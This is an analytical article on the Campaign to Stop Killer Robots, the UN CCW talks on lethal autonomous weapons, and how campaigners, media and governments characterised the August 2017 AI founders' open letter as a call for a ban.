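# The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots and the 2017 founders' letter to the UN

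## The UN weapons talks, the campaign and the letter in August 2017

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots is an international coalition of non-governmental organisations (NGOs) that seeks a treaty against fully autonomous weapons, its term for weapons that, once activated, select and attack targets without human control. On 21 August 2017, 116 founders of artificial intelligence (AI) and robotics companies, including Elon Musk, published an open letter about these weapons. They addressed it to the states party to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which had discussed them since 2014 under the name "lethal autonomous weapons systems". The campaign welcomed the letter and pressed governments to heed it, although it did not include a call for the ban the campaign wanted.

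### The CCW and its consensus rule

States adopted the CCW on 10 October 1980, and it entered into force in 1983. Its purpose is to ban or restrict weapons that cause needless suffering to combatants or harm civilians indiscriminately. The main treaty is a framework, and the bans and restrictions are in its protocols, each a legally binding agreement on one type of weapon. *The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons*, by the UN's disarmament office, UNODA, lists five protocols: on fragments that X-rays cannot detect, on mines and booby traps, on incendiary weapons, on blinding lasers, and on explosives left behind after a war. At the end of 2016, 123 states had joined the treaty; they are called High Contracting Parties.

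States agreed on the CCW's 1995 protocol banning blinding lasers before anyone had used such a laser in war. Campaigners against autonomous weapons have cited it as proof that the CCW can ban a weapon preemptively.

Under Article 8 of the United Nations' *Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Certain Conventional Weapons* (1980), any High Contracting Party may propose a new protocol on a weapon that the existing protocols do not cover. The UN Secretary-General passes the proposal to the other parties and asks whether they want a conference on it. If a majority of at least eighteen parties does, the Secretary-General must convene one and invite all states. The conference may then agree on the protocol, which enters into force six months after twenty states have consented to it and binds only the states that consent.

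In practice, CCW states decide by consensus, although on paper a majority could start the process toward a ban and an unwilling state could stay out. A proposal passes only if no state objects, so any single state can block a proposal to start negotiations, as the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2018) explained in a briefing for journalists. A government that dislikes a possible protocol can therefore stop all the others from negotiating one inside the CCW, as well as decline to join it.

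The consensus rule applies even to small matters. According to the United Nations' *Final report* (2017) on that year's annual meeting, the chairperson had consulted states about a new agenda item on the harm that conventional weapons cause in places where civilians are concentrated. States did not reach consensus on the revised agenda, so the meeting used the earlier one.

### From informal talks to a cancelled meeting

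Autonomous weapons first came before a UN body as a human rights question. In May 2013 Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, presented a report on them to the Human Rights Council. Two dozen countries welcomed it (Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, 2017), but several said the matter belonged in disarmament talks. That November the states party to the CCW agreed to take up the issue.

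The talks began cautiously, with one week of informal expert meetings a year in 2014, 2015 and 2016. The chairpersons wrote the reports "under their own responsibility", according to the United Nations' *Final Document of the Fifth Review Conference* (2016), so no government had to endorse any conclusion. The Arms Control Association, a research and advocacy group in Washington, reported that officials at the third meeting, on 11–15 April 2016, recommended more formal talks for the following year.

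The decision fell to the Review Conference that CCW states hold every five years, which met in Geneva from 12 to 16 December 2016. On the last day, the states created a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapons systems. They gave it ten days of meetings in 2017 and named Ambassador Amandeep Singh Gill of India as its chair. Russia had called formal talks premature, but Abramson (2017) reported in *Talks to Explore ‘Killer Robots’ Ban* that it did not block the consensus needed to create the group.

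Abramson described the group's first tasks as defining the weapons and applying existing international law to them. The states had not committed themselves even to negotiating a treaty. In *Formal talks should lead to killer robots ban* (2016), the campaign called the two weeks of meetings "the bare minimum" for credible progress, but it was encouraged that earlier groups of this kind had led to negotiations on new protocols. It also counted 19 states in favour of a ban by then, five of them new that week, and noted that China had for the first time seen a need for a new international instrument. France, the United Kingdom and the United States supported the group but wanted much less from it, proposing that it concentrate on sharing good practice and on making states' legal reviews of new weapons more transparent.

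The CCW then ran out of money for its meetings, which depend on dues that the UN assesses for each participating state. The December decision had scheduled the group's first session for April 2017 if the finances were in order by 1 March, and otherwise for 21–25 August. On 30 May Ambassador Matthew Rowland of the United Kingdom, who was due to chair the CCW's annual meeting that year, announced that the August session would not take place either.

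The campaign laid much of the blame on Brazil. According to its release *Diplomatic Efforts to Address Killer Robots Falter* (2017), Brazil owed 86 percent of the outstanding contributions to four humanitarian disarmament treaties, including the CCW, and had last paid its CCW dues in 2010. The percentage covers all four treaties together, so Brazil's share of the CCW's own shortfall may have been different. Toby Walsh, who organised the founders' letter, put the sum at stake at "a few hundred thousand dollars", which is small by the standards of arms diplomacy. A second session was still scheduled for 13–17 November, but only if enough money came in, as Schmitt (2017) noted in *Money Woes Curtail ‘Killer Robot’ Talks*. By late August, CCW states had gone sixteen months without a substantive discussion of autonomous weapons.

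### The campaign and its demand

Seven NGOs founded the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots at a meeting in New York on 19 October 2012, and the coalition launched publicly in London the following April. Its launch statement, *Urgent Action Needed to Ban Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2013), lists a steering committee of nine organisations. The international members included Human Rights Watch, the Nobel Women's Initiative and the Pugwash Conferences, a scientists' movement against weapons of mass destruction. The national members included Article 36 from Britain and Mines Action Canada. Several of the organisations had worked on the successful campaigns for treaties against landmines, cluster munitions and blinding lasers. Jody Williams, who won the 1997 Nobel Peace Prize for the landmine campaign, spoke at the launch.

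In 2015 the coalition had 54 member organisations in 25 countries, according to Scientific American's *Ban Killer Robots before They Become Weapons of Mass Destruction*. By August 2018, when Mary Wareham addressed CCW delegates for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2018), it had grown to 76 in 32 countries. Wareham had been its coordinator from the start. She was advocacy director of the arms division at Human Rights Watch, which coordinated the coalition, and had earlier worked on the treaties against landmines and cluster munitions. In practice she was the campaign's spokesperson, both at the Geneva talks and to the press.

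From the start, the campaign asked for a comprehensive preemptive ban on the development, production and use of fully autonomous weapons. Its members argued that a machine lacks the judgement to tell soldiers from civilians or to weigh whether an attack is proportionate. They also argued that nobody would clearly be legally responsible for what it did, because the commander, the programmer and the manufacturer could each blame someone else. They expected an arms race, and feared that governments would go to war more readily with fewer of their own soldiers at risk. Their underlying objection was moral. They believed that a machine should not take a human life at all, however much the technology improved. The campaign wanted humans to keep making the decision to attack, but did not oppose military robots or autonomy in general.

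In 2013 the campaign left open where states should negotiate the treaty. Once governments had moved the subject to the CCW, it directed its demand there. In August 2017, in *Company founders demand UN action on killer robots*, it urged states to use the GGE "to begin negotiations on a new CCW protocol by the end of 2018", one that would preemptively ban fully autonomous weapons. The deadline could apply to starting the negotiations or to finishing them. The second reading is more likely, because a year later the campaign asked for a mandate, to be agreed in November 2018, to negotiate a protocol by the end of 2019. Either timetable was ambitious, because the GGE had not yet met and any state could block its decisions.

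### The founders' letter

Walsh, a professor of AI at the University of New South Wales (UNSW) in Sydney, had helped release a similar open letter in July 2015 at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI) in Buenos Aires. That letter, from AI and robotics researchers, explicitly called for "a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control", as quoted at the time by CSER, a Cambridge research centre on existential risk. The Conversation reported that more than 1,000 researchers had signed by the day of its release, along with public figures such as Stephen Hawking, Noam Chomsky and Musk. Two years later, more than 20,000 people had signed, of whom more than 3,100 worked in AI or robotics.

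For the second letter Walsh turned to people who had started companies. He gave two reasons in an interview for IEEE Spectrum's *Industry Urges United Nations to Ban Lethal Autonomous Weapons*. He wanted to show that the industry shared the researchers' concerns, and he wanted to give some impetus to the stalled UN talks. The timing served the second purpose. Walsh sat on the committee of the 2017 IJCAI conference, which opened in Melbourne on 21 August, the very day on which the GGE should have begun its work, and he released the letter there. (Some American pages carry the date 20 August because of the time difference.)

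In their short letter, the founders welcomed the creation of the GGE, offered it their engineers' technical advice, and regretted that its first meeting had been cancelled because of unpaid dues. They warned that autonomous weapons could make wars faster and larger and could fall into the hands of terrorists, despots and hackers. They asked the High Contracting Parties to prevent an arms race and find a way to protect people from these dangers.

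The letter lists each signatory with a company and a position. Ryan Gariepy, founder and chief technology officer of the Canadian firm Clearpath Robotics, signed first. Musk signed as founder of SpaceX and co-founder of Tesla, and Mustafa Suleyman as founder and head of applied AI at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London. Most of the others ran much smaller businesses, many of them robotics start-ups, from Estonia to Mexico. A few were better known as scientists than as entrepreneurs: Yoshua Bengio signed as founder of Element AI, Stuart Russell as founder of Bayesian Logic, and Jürgen Schmidhuber as a founder of Nnaisense. The list includes no large arms manufacturer.

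Published totals differ, mainly because Walsh kept adding names. The UNSW press release, which the Future of Life Institute published as *Killer robots* (2017), gives 116 founders from 26 countries. The number of companies was lower because co-founders often signed together. On 25 August, the campaign updated its own post to 126 founders from 28 countries, adding Latvia and New Zealand. UNSW's *Killer robots*, the page Walsh maintained, gives 137 founders from 28 countries.

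The surviving lists support the later figures. The copy of *An Open Letter to the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* that the campaign hosts lists 125 different people, or 126 if Suleyman, who has two entries, is counted twice. A later copy, the Future of Life Institute's *An Open Letter to the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2017), shows a total of 110 "signatures", but that is the number of lines on the list. Those lines name 137 different people, including the deep-learning pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who is not on the earlier list.

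Suleyman probably appears twice because Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, joined after him, and whoever added their joint entry forgot to delete the old one. Neither the press release nor the campaign's post mentions Hassabis among the prominent signatories. The list that the campaign hosts, however, includes the line "Demis Hassabis & Mustafa Suleyman", with Suleyman alone a few lines further down. *Leaders of Top Robotics and AI Companies Call for Ban* (Conn, 2017), a Future of Life Institute article dated 20 August, already includes Hassabis, so he may have joined within hours of the release, unless somebody revised the article later.

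The 2017 letter was new because people signed it as founders of companies. Many of them, including Musk and Russell, had signed the 2015 letter as individuals. Companies had kept almost entirely out of the debate. According to the press release, only Gariepy's Clearpath Robotics had formally called for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons, in 2014. The organisers could therefore present the founders' letter as the first joint stance by AI and robotics companies, from people whose products armed forces might want to buy and adapt. That description is a little generous, because Clearpath had adopted its position as a company, while the 2017 letter was signed by founders, and nothing on the list indicates that their boards or investors had agreed to it.

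## How the campaign presented the letter to governments

After Walsh released the letter, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots urged governments to "heed" the founders in a post on its website, *Company founders demand UN action on killer robots*, last updated on 25 August. Most of the post is about who had signed and what worried them. The campaign picked out the letter's most vivid phrases, about despots, terrorists, hacked weapons and a Pandora's box that would be hard to close. It stressed that the founders "feel especially responsible in raising this alarm", and passed on their offer of technical help to the CCW process, which it called "faltering". It illustrated the post with a photograph of Pepper, a robot made by the French company Aldebaran, because Aldebaran's founder, Jerome Monceaux, had signed the letter.

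The post's strongest arguments come from three signatories whom the campaign quoted separately from the letter. Bengio said that using AI in autonomous weapons "hurts my sense of ethics" and would hurt the development of AI's good applications. He wanted the world to treat these weapons as it treats biological, chemical and nuclear ones. Russell called a treaty banning autonomous weapons "vital for national and international security" and warned of vast swarms of lethal microdrones, which he counted as new weapons of mass destruction. Gariepy said that autonomous weapons were "on the cusp of development right now" and could do real harm to innocent people.

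The post mentions a ban several times, but never as something the letter asks for. The mentions are in Russell's remark, in a reminder that Gariepy's company had endorsed a ban three years earlier, and in a paragraph on the 2015 letter. The campaign's own demand for a CCW protocol is in a separate paragraph near the end. The campaign accurately described the founders' letter as a demand for "urgent action", but a hurried reader could still have concluded that 126 founders wanted a ban.

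Human Rights Watch was blunter, using the letter as an argument against delay in *Private Sector Demands Action on Killer Robots* (2017), a dispatch of 23 August. It wrote that the founders had every reason to be dismayed about the cancelled meeting, and that governments should respond with stronger and swifter action, "not dithering". It named Brazil as the most notable of the states in arrears, while the founders had mentioned only "a small number of states". It also replied to commentators who doubted that countries could agree on a ban, or that a treaty would work, by saying that none of them was making a serious case for developing such weapons unchecked. That may be true, but it does not answer their doubts, since a person can dislike the weapons and still expect a treaty to fail.

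Human Rights Watch then asked for several things that the founders had not. It wanted countries to adopt national laws banning the weapons and to start negotiating a treaty in 2018. It also wanted willing states to conclude a ban "in another forum" if the CCW stayed inactive for the rest of the year. The founders had addressed only the CCW, and had praised it for creating the GGE. The threat to go elsewhere came from the campaign, and Wareham had already made it after the August session was cancelled, saying that "nations must find other ways to maintain the momentum toward a ban" if the CCW could not act. UNA-UK's *UN talks on ‘killer robots’ faltering* (2017) reprints her remark.

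Other member groups also published responses, some more careful than others about the wording. Article 36's *We do not have long to act* takes its title from the letter and describes the letter as a call on the CCW to redouble its effort. The British group was encouraged that the people who build and sell the technology felt a special responsibility to raise the alarm. It argued that scientists and the public both have a part in working out the risks of a new technology, so that states can respond adequately. It wanted urgent multilateral action, "whether within the CCW or elsewhere". It mentioned a ban only as something researchers had called for in 2015 and, in a closing line, as the campaign's position.

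The Canadian government had been asking for further discussion and a clearer definition of "meaningful human control". Project Ploughshares' *Canadians among experts calling for UN action on killer robots* (2017) named the letter's two Canadian signatories, Gariepy and Bengio, and asked Canada and countries like it to heed the experts. UNA-UK, the British United Nations association, wanted its own government to declare a national moratorium on developing the weapons. It also gave the least accurate account of the letter, reporting that Musk had "called for an outright ban" alongside 116 experts. Musk was one of the 116, and the letter does not call for an outright ban.

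### Reading the letter to diplomats

On 30 August Germany's ambassador, Biontino, convened an informal event on lethal autonomous weapons. Wareham, speaking for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, began by drawing the diplomats' attention to the letter because the founders had addressed it specifically to the CCW. She mentioned its wide press coverage over the past week, then went through it almost sentence by sentence.

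Her selection from the letter differed from the one in the campaign's post. She left out the references to despots, terrorists and hackers, and the warnings about an arms race and about wars too fast for humans to follow. She kept only the Pandora's box and the closing plea for protection from the letter's alarming language. But she read out nearly everything about procedure: the founders' welcome for the GGE, their engineers' readiness to advise it, their praise for Gill as chair, their regret over the unpaid dues, and their request that states "double their efforts" in November. She gave no reason for the choice, but the most likely one is that her listeners could act on the procedural points by paying their dues and preparing for the meeting.

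The founders had expressed regret, but Wareham said the campaign was "dismayed and appalled" that nobody had sorted out the finances. She called it unacceptable for the technology to advance rapidly while the talks were stalled. Meanwhile, she said, the campaign was urging the major debtors to pay, preparing a publication on each country's policy, and lobbying more in capitals.

She argued in passing that the new letter should count as support for the 2015 call for a ban. She closed with a more modest request, that states heed the founders and get the diplomatic process "back on track urgently". The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots chose this request for its web summary, *Statement to Germany's informal event on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2017).

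### The November meeting

After August, the campaign's main statements to governments no longer mentioned the letter. On 10 October, Wareham addressed the First Committee, the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee, calling 2017 "a lost year thus far" without mentioning the founders (Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, 2017). The GGE finally met in Geneva on 13–17 November, and her statement there for the campaign on 15 November did not mention them either. She said "thousands of experts" in AI and robotics were calling for a treaty to prohibit weapons without meaningful human control. Both the number and the demand fit the 2015 letter rather than the founders' letter. A week later, she also left the letter out of the campaign's *Statement to the Convention on Conventional Weapons Meeting of High Contracting Parties* (2017).

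She came closest in an editorial for delegates on the opening day, *The Urgent Need to Retain Human Control of Weapon Systems* (Wareham, 2017), where she wrote that hundreds of AI and robotics experts had demanded "swifter and stronger action" in recent months. She presumably had the founders in mind, among others, but the only appeals she identified were newer ones from Australia and Canada. She also repeated the threat to leave the CCW, which she now called an "inconclusive talk shop". In the same newsletter, Paul Hannon of Mines Action Canada gave a precedent for leaving. He wrote that when the CCW failed to take clear action on landmines and cluster munitions, a few countries banned them at home, and two strong treaties followed.

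By then the campaign had newer and more explicit material than the founders' letter. On 6 November AI researchers in Australia and Canada had published letters to their prime ministers, asking each country to become the twentieth to support a ban. Walsh had organised the Australian letter, and Bengio and Hinton had helped write the Canadian one, so some of the people behind the founders' letter were now asking for more. At the campaign's briefing in Geneva on 13 November, Walsh spoke about the two national letters, and Russell, another signatory of the founders' letter, showed *Slaughterbots*, an eight-minute film by the Future of Life Institute. Wareham (2018) writes in *Report on Activities* that media interest in the meetings began in earnest with the national letters and that the film was central to the coverage that followed.

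Two member organisations used the founders' letter at the GGE. Human Rights Watch (2017) reminded delegates that the letter had come out "at the very time" when they should have been meeting, and told states to listen to "these true experts". It carefully described the letter as "consistent with the call for a ban". Erin Hunt, speaking for Mines Action Canada, was less careful and said that the founders were "calling for a preemptive ban".

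The campaign never explained why it stopped citing the letter. One plausible reason is that the founders had asked for a serious effort at the November meeting, which was now taking place. To argue for a treaty, the campaign could cite documents that explicitly called for one. Four months later, in March 2018, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2018) wrote to Google about Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used computer vision to sort drone footage, and invited the company to support a ban publicly. As evidence of sympathy inside Google, it cited DeepMind's 2016 submission to a British parliamentary committee, which supported a ban by treaty, and noted that Hassabis and 21 DeepMind colleagues had signed the 2015 letter. It again left out the founders' letter, which was much more recent and which Hassabis and Suleyman had both signed.

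### What the letter was worth to the campaign

The letter most obviously helped the campaign answer the charge that a ban would stifle innovation. The same software can steer a delivery robot or a weapon, and delegates in Geneva asked whether banning such weapons would hold back civilian robotics. Wareham assured them that the campaign was not trying to stifle AI or robotics. Noel Sharkey, who chaired the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a founding member of the campaign, answered in more detail in the committee's statement (ICRAC, 2017). He said a ban would apply only to autonomy in selecting targets and applying violent force, and would not affect any other uses, including military ones.

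A campaigner can only offer an assurance that a ban would not have harmful side effects. The same claim carries more weight from people who make their living from robots and would lose business if they were wrong. Hunt drew this conclusion openly for Mines Action Canada, telling the GGE that the founders' letter and the national letters showed worries about a ban's side effects to be "misplaced". That overstates the founders' letter, which did not discuss a ban or what one would do to the founders' businesses. Bengio had said that the weapons themselves would hurt AI's good applications, but only in his own comment. The large arms manufacturers, which had the most to lose, had not signed.

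The offer of technical advice was more awkward for the campaign. It was clearly useful, because some delegations, as Hunt complained, kept saying they were uncertain what the talks were about. The campaign relayed the offer twice in August. Yet by October Wareham was objecting to "too much reliance on outside experts" in the GGE's draft programme, and in November Human Rights Watch told the meeting that it existed for governments to deliberate, not to question academics. The campaign probably worried that states would go on listening to experts instead of negotiating, although neither organisation put it quite that way. Sean Legassick of DeepMind did speak on the technology panel. By Wareham's account, he affirmed the company's support for a ban and argued against deploying any weapon without human control.

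The letter drew press attention at once, in large part because of Musk's name. Fortune (2017) opened its 20 August report with Musk and Suleyman, and Human Rights Watch subtitled its dispatch "An Open Letter from Elon Musk and 115 Others". Fortune also noted that the letter was "more circumspect" than the accompanying press release, which referred to a ban. The timing was good for the campaign. The August session in Geneva had been cancelled, so journalists had no meeting to report on, and the letter made the cancellation part of the news.

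It is harder to say whether the letter also helped bring about the November meeting. In late August, Human Rights Watch still doubted that the session would go ahead. Brazil paid its overdue contributions at the end of September, about five weeks after the letter appeared, and Wareham credited the payment with making the meeting possible. In discussing the payment, she mentioned the campaign's own appeals to Brazil, which had begun before the letter, but not the founders. The publicity may have added some embarrassment, but the only evidence for this is that Brazil paid after the letter appeared. On the first day of the meeting, Brazil called for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons for the first time.

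## What the letter asked for, compared with a ban

*An Open Letter to the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* makes three requests of the High Contracting Parties, without specifying a measure in any of them. It first asks the states in the GGE to "work hard at finding means to prevent an arms race", to protect civilians from the weapons' "misuse" and to avoid destabilising effects. It then urges the states to "double their efforts" in November, and ends by imploring them to "find a way to protect us all". The letter does not contain the words "ban", "prohibition", "treaty", "protocol", "negotiation" or "law". It also does not mention human control, which both the campaign and the 2015 letter used to define the weapons they wanted to ban.

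The word "misuse" fits least well with a ban. Asking for protection against the misuse of a weapon seems to allow that it could be used properly, whereas the campaign objected to any use of a fully autonomous weapon. The founders may not have weighed the word so carefully, and their warnings support a ban. They described what the weapons would do "once developed", and wrote of a Pandora's box that would be hard to close. Anyone who takes that warning seriously has a reason to stop the weapons before they exist, which is the purpose of a preemptive ban. But the founders did not draw this conclusion in the letter, and left the choice of remedy to the states.

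The campaign was much more specific about what it wanted.

| | Founders' letter | The campaign's demand in August 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal form | None named | A legally binding CCW protocol |
| Weapons covered | "Lethal autonomous weapons", with no definition | Fully autonomous weapons: those that, once activated, select and attack targets without human control |
| Acts forbidden | None named | Development, production and use |
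| Deadline | None for a result, only more effort at the November 2017 meeting | Negotiations on the protocol by the end of 2018 |
| Forum | The CCW | The CCW, or another forum if it stayed inactive |
| Duties on the signatories themselves | None, only an offer of technical advice | None separately; states would have to enforce the ban on companies |

The founders' letter did not define lethal autonomous weapons, so a government could agree with every line of it and still maintain that it had no such weapons. The 2015 letter defined autonomous weapons as those that "select and engage targets without human intervention", including armed quadcopters that hunt for people but not cruise missiles or remotely piloted drones. *On the Autonomy and Threat of “Killer Robots”* (Ganascia, Tessier and Powers, 2018) criticizes even this definition as too vague, noting that it shortens the definition in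 a 2012 US Department of Defense directive, which also covers weapons that a human supervises and can override.

The founders also made no promises about their own businesses. They wrote that others might repurpose their technology for weapons, but did not promise to refuse weapons work or to check how customers used their products. The researchers had at least declared in 2015 that most of them had "no interest in building AI weapons". Some of the founders made such a promise only in 2018, in a separate pledge.

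### Measures that would have met one demand but not the other

Suppose that the CCW states had decided against a ban and had agreed on some of these measures instead:

- A political declaration that humans remain responsible for every attack. States that would never sign a treaty might accept it, but it would not be legally binding.
- A code of conduct for armed forces, which might keep autonomous weapons out of towns and require a record of who authorised each attack. This would address misuse, on the assumption that armies have the weapons.
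- Export limits to keep the weapons away from terrorists and from governments likely to turn them on their own people. The exporting countries could keep theirs.
- Technical standards that make the weapons harder to hack.
- A binding protocol that restricts the weapons without abolishing them. The CCW has a precedent in its protocol on incendiary weapons, which limits where armed forces may use them.

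Each of these measures responds to something the founders asked for in their letter. The campaign would have regarded all of them as failures, because states could go on developing, producing and using fully autonomous weapons. The founders did not claim in the letter that only a ban would "protect us all", though a founder might argue that half-measures would not work, and may be right. An effective ban would also have met all their requests, so the letter is compatible with a ban but does not require one.

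Some signatories were considering measures of this sort. Speaking only for himself, Gariepy favoured an international ban but told IEEE Spectrum that he did not know how to write a purely technological one. He had found no feature that makes a semi-autonomous weapon fully autonomous and that an outsider could easily check. As a practical step he proposed "auditable fail-safes", which would not stop a weapon from firing on its own but would make it possible to hold accountable whoever had authorised it to kill. He also thought the UN talks could do a great deal of good by establishing that war should not be fought this way, since that would put pressure on governments even without a specific ban.

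### How the letter became a call for a ban

UNSW's engineering faculty put the word "ban" into the press release that the Future of Life Institute republished. The faculty wrote in the headline that the companies were urging the UN "to ban lethal autonomous weapons", and in the first sentence that the letter urged the UN to address the problem and "ban their use internationally". A ban on use alone is less than the campaign wanted, because it would let states develop and stockpile the weapons. The faculty quoted the letter's warnings almost in full, along with its closing plea, but left out the passage in which the founders asked states to find "means" to prevent an arms race. A reader of the release therefore could not see how open-ended the main request was.

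Two signatories did call for a ban in the release, in their own names. Russell did so in the remark about a treaty that the campaign quoted, and Gariepy said that developing lethal autonomous weapons was "unwise, unethical and should be banned on an international scale". Walsh, who is not on the list of founders, said he strongly supported the call by humanitarian organisations for a UN ban.

Bengio came close to calling for a ban when he compared autonomous weapons to biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. Treaties ban the first two outright, but for decades governments had mostly tried to limit the spread of nuclear weapons, so the comparison does not commit him to a ban. His part in the Canadian letter that November makes clear that he supported one. Musk, whose name appeared in the headlines, contributed no statement to the release.

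Several journalists reported that the founders had called for a ban, a natural reading for anyone working quickly from the release. Gibbs (2017), in the Guardian article *Elon Musk leads 116 experts calling for outright ban of killer robots*, extended the ban to cover development as well as use. Gibbs also wrote that the founders wanted "morally wrong" autonomous weapons added to the list of weapons banned under the CCW. The founders had not asked for that, and "morally wrong" comes from Bengio's personal comment. Bhandari reported on the news site SciDev.Net that the founders had called for an international treaty to ban killer robots.

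IEEE Spectrum described the letter as "urging the United Nations to ban" the weapons, even though it printed the whole letter directly below that sentence. At Fortune, Morris (2017) noticed the gap between the letter and the release and wrote only that the founders were calling for "strict oversight", but the article's headline was *Elon Musk and AI Experts Call for Total Ban on Robotic Weapons*. "Strict oversight" is much closer to what the letter said, although the founders did not ask for oversight in particular.

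The university published two other versions. UNSW's *World’s tech leaders urge UN to ban killer robots* mentions a ban in its headline but not in its opening sentence, where the founders urge the UN against opening a Pandora's box. Walsh's own page, UNSW's *Open Letter to UN*, has almost the same headline and opening sentence as the press release, but without the ban. There, the companies urge the UN "to act on" lethal autonomous weapons and to "urgently address the challenge", which is a more accurate description of the letter. This page has the later total of 137 founders, so Walsh or a colleague updated it after the release. It is not known whether somebody removed the ban then, or whether this was the original wording and the press office had added the ban.

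The misreading also appeared in academic writing, and not only among supporters of a ban. Ganascia and colleagues, who criticised the 2015 letter's claims in detail, described the founders' letter in passing as urging the UN "to resume its work towards a ban", though the GGE had no such task.

### Did the letter support the 2015 call?

On 30 August Wareham, speaking for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, told diplomats that the founders' letter "should be viewed as supporting" the 2015 call. She noted that many of the founders had signed both letters, and pointed to the "multiple concerns" they had expressed and their demand that the CCW take preventive action. She would not have needed to tell diplomats how to view the letter if the founders had asked for a ban in it.

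She was right about the shared signatures, at least for the best-known people. Musk, Hassabis and Russell are on the copy of the 2015 letter that the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2015) distributed, and Hinton is on another early copy, Portside's *Autonomous Weapons*. A longer selection of names in Ecohustler's *Slaughterbots* adds Suleyman, Bengio and Schmidhuber. These three probably signed before the founders' letter came out, but the selection doesn't prove it because, judging by its higher signature total, it dates from after August 2017.

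These selections omit three other founders whom the press release mentioned prominently: Gariepy, Esben Østergaard of the Danish firm Universal Robots, and Monceaux of Aldebaran. They may still have signed, because Ecohustler's copy names only about sixty of more than 22,000 signatories. Wareham did not say how many founders signed both letters. Most founders were not famous enough to appear in any selection, so the overlap among the leading names is a poor guide to how many of the others signed both.

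Walsh helped organise both letters, and both contain warnings about terrorists, an arms race and a "third revolution in warfare". In the press release, Walsh recalled the researchers' call for a ban and presented the new letter as "adding the support of the AI and robotics industry".

The letters differ most clearly on how to prevent an arms race. In the Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015), the researchers wrote that it "should be prevented by a ban". The founders had the same aim in 2017 but asked states to find the "means". Musk and Russell signed both letters, so they had already told governments which means they favoured. The 2015 letter is no guide to the views of founders who signed only in 2017. They agreed to a text that lets states choose the remedy, and may have signed for that reason.

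People can share the founders' alarm and still doubt a ban, so the alarm alone does not settle the matter. Mary-Anne Williams, a roboticist at the University of Technology Sydney, had signed the 2015 letter, and in August 2017 she still told IEEE Spectrum that state-sponsored killer robots were "a terrifying prospect". But she now thought that enforcing a ban would be "highly problematic", and that it might leave countries such as Australia without defensive robots against opponents who ignored it. She concluded that a ban "cannot be the only strategy". The 2015 letter asked for a ban only on offensive weapons, so her worry about defensive ones applies more to the campaign's demand than to the text she had signed. Williams was not one of the founders, but a founder who had never endorsed a ban could have had the same reservations.

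Wareham's point about preventive action has a similar weakness. The founders asked states to prevent an arms race, while a preemptive ban prevents the weapons themselves. Governments can slow an arms race in other ways, such as by limiting the number of weapons. Human Rights Watch blurred the same distinction when it described the letter as a call for diplomatic action "to prevent the development and use of fully autonomous weapons".

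The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots seems to have been aware of the difference between the letters. In 2015 it wrote that the signatories "call for" a ban and quoted the sentence that did so, but in August 2017 it wrote only of "urgent action". Wareham's reading is fair for prominent individuals, several of whom had publicly supported a ban, but when applied to the letter it attributes that position to more than a hundred founders, only some of whom had taken it.

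Neither Walsh nor any of the signatories has publicly explained why the founders' letter does not repeat the 2015 demand for a ban. When IEEE Spectrum asked Walsh how, specifically, he hoped states would "find a way to protect us all", he replied that he believed an international ban was "likely the best way", but he did not discuss the drafting. The copy of *An Open Letter to the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* attached to a Dutch parliamentary paper has one of the shortest lists of names, so it is probably an early one, and its text is the same as in later copies. An earlier version that included a ban is therefore unlikely to have circulated after the release.

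There are two plausible reasons the letter did not explicitly ask for a ban. Company founders have investors and customers to consider, so more of them may have been willing to sign a text that did not commit them to one. The letter was also addressed to every CCW state, including those that opposed a ban and could block one under the consensus rule, so an open-ended request may have seemed more useful in Geneva. But if the organisers wanted to keep the founders uncommitted, the press release undermined that aim on the first day.

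## What states and signatories did afterwards

The 86 countries at the GGE's first meeting, in November 2017, disagreed about what to do next. Venezuela, speaking for the more than 100 states of the Non-Aligned Movement, wanted to start negotiating new law. France and Germany proposed a non-binding political declaration and a code of conduct. Israel, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States strongly opposed discussing even politically binding measures, according to Wareham. Most states thought the draft report lacked ambition and urgency, and Gill, the chair, said he shared their disappointment.

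A week later, the High Contracting Parties scheduled ten days of meetings for the group in 2018, according to the United Nations. That was twice as long as the group had met in 2017, but no more than states had planned for that year before the money ran out.

By February 2018, Wareham wrote, the campaign wanted states to negotiate a protocol by the end of 2019, but they did not agree to begin negotiations. The CCW's 2018 annual meeting ended at five minutes to midnight on 23 November with an agreement to keep talking. In its release *Fragile diplomatic talks on killer robots limp forward* (2018), the campaign counted 28 states in favour of a ban, six more than a year earlier, and complained that Russia alone had cut the next year's meetings from ten days to seven. The Arms Control Association also held Russia responsible for blocking the consensus needed for negotiations. Israel, Australia,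 South Korea and the United States had also indicated that they could not support negotiating a treaty, in the CCW or anywhere else.

### Governments' answers to the letter

The Netherlands gave the clearest answer to the founders' letter. The Dutch parliament's foreign affairs committee asked the government for its view of the letter, and Foreign Minister Koenders replied on 25 October 2017 in *Brief van de Minister van Buitenlandse Zaken* (Ministerie van Buitenlandse Zaken, 2017). He addressed parliament rather than the founders, but went through their letter point by point.

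Koenders agreed with much of the letter. The Netherlands had worked to create the GGE, and he shared the founders' disappointment about the cancelled meeting. He understood their fear that AI and robotics could lead to weapons outside meaningful human control. He wrote that no such weapons existed yet and that his government rejected their development and use. He therefore supported the founders' call to keep debating the matter in the CCW.

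He then observed that the founders had made a general appeal without going into specific measures, such as a moratorium on developing and using the weapons. He thought they were right not to, because the debate was complex and states differed widely on definitions and positions. He promised to seek a working definition for the GGE, more discussion of meaningful human control, and a unanimous conclusion that all weapons must comply with international law. He also wanted states to make more use of legal reviews of new weapons.

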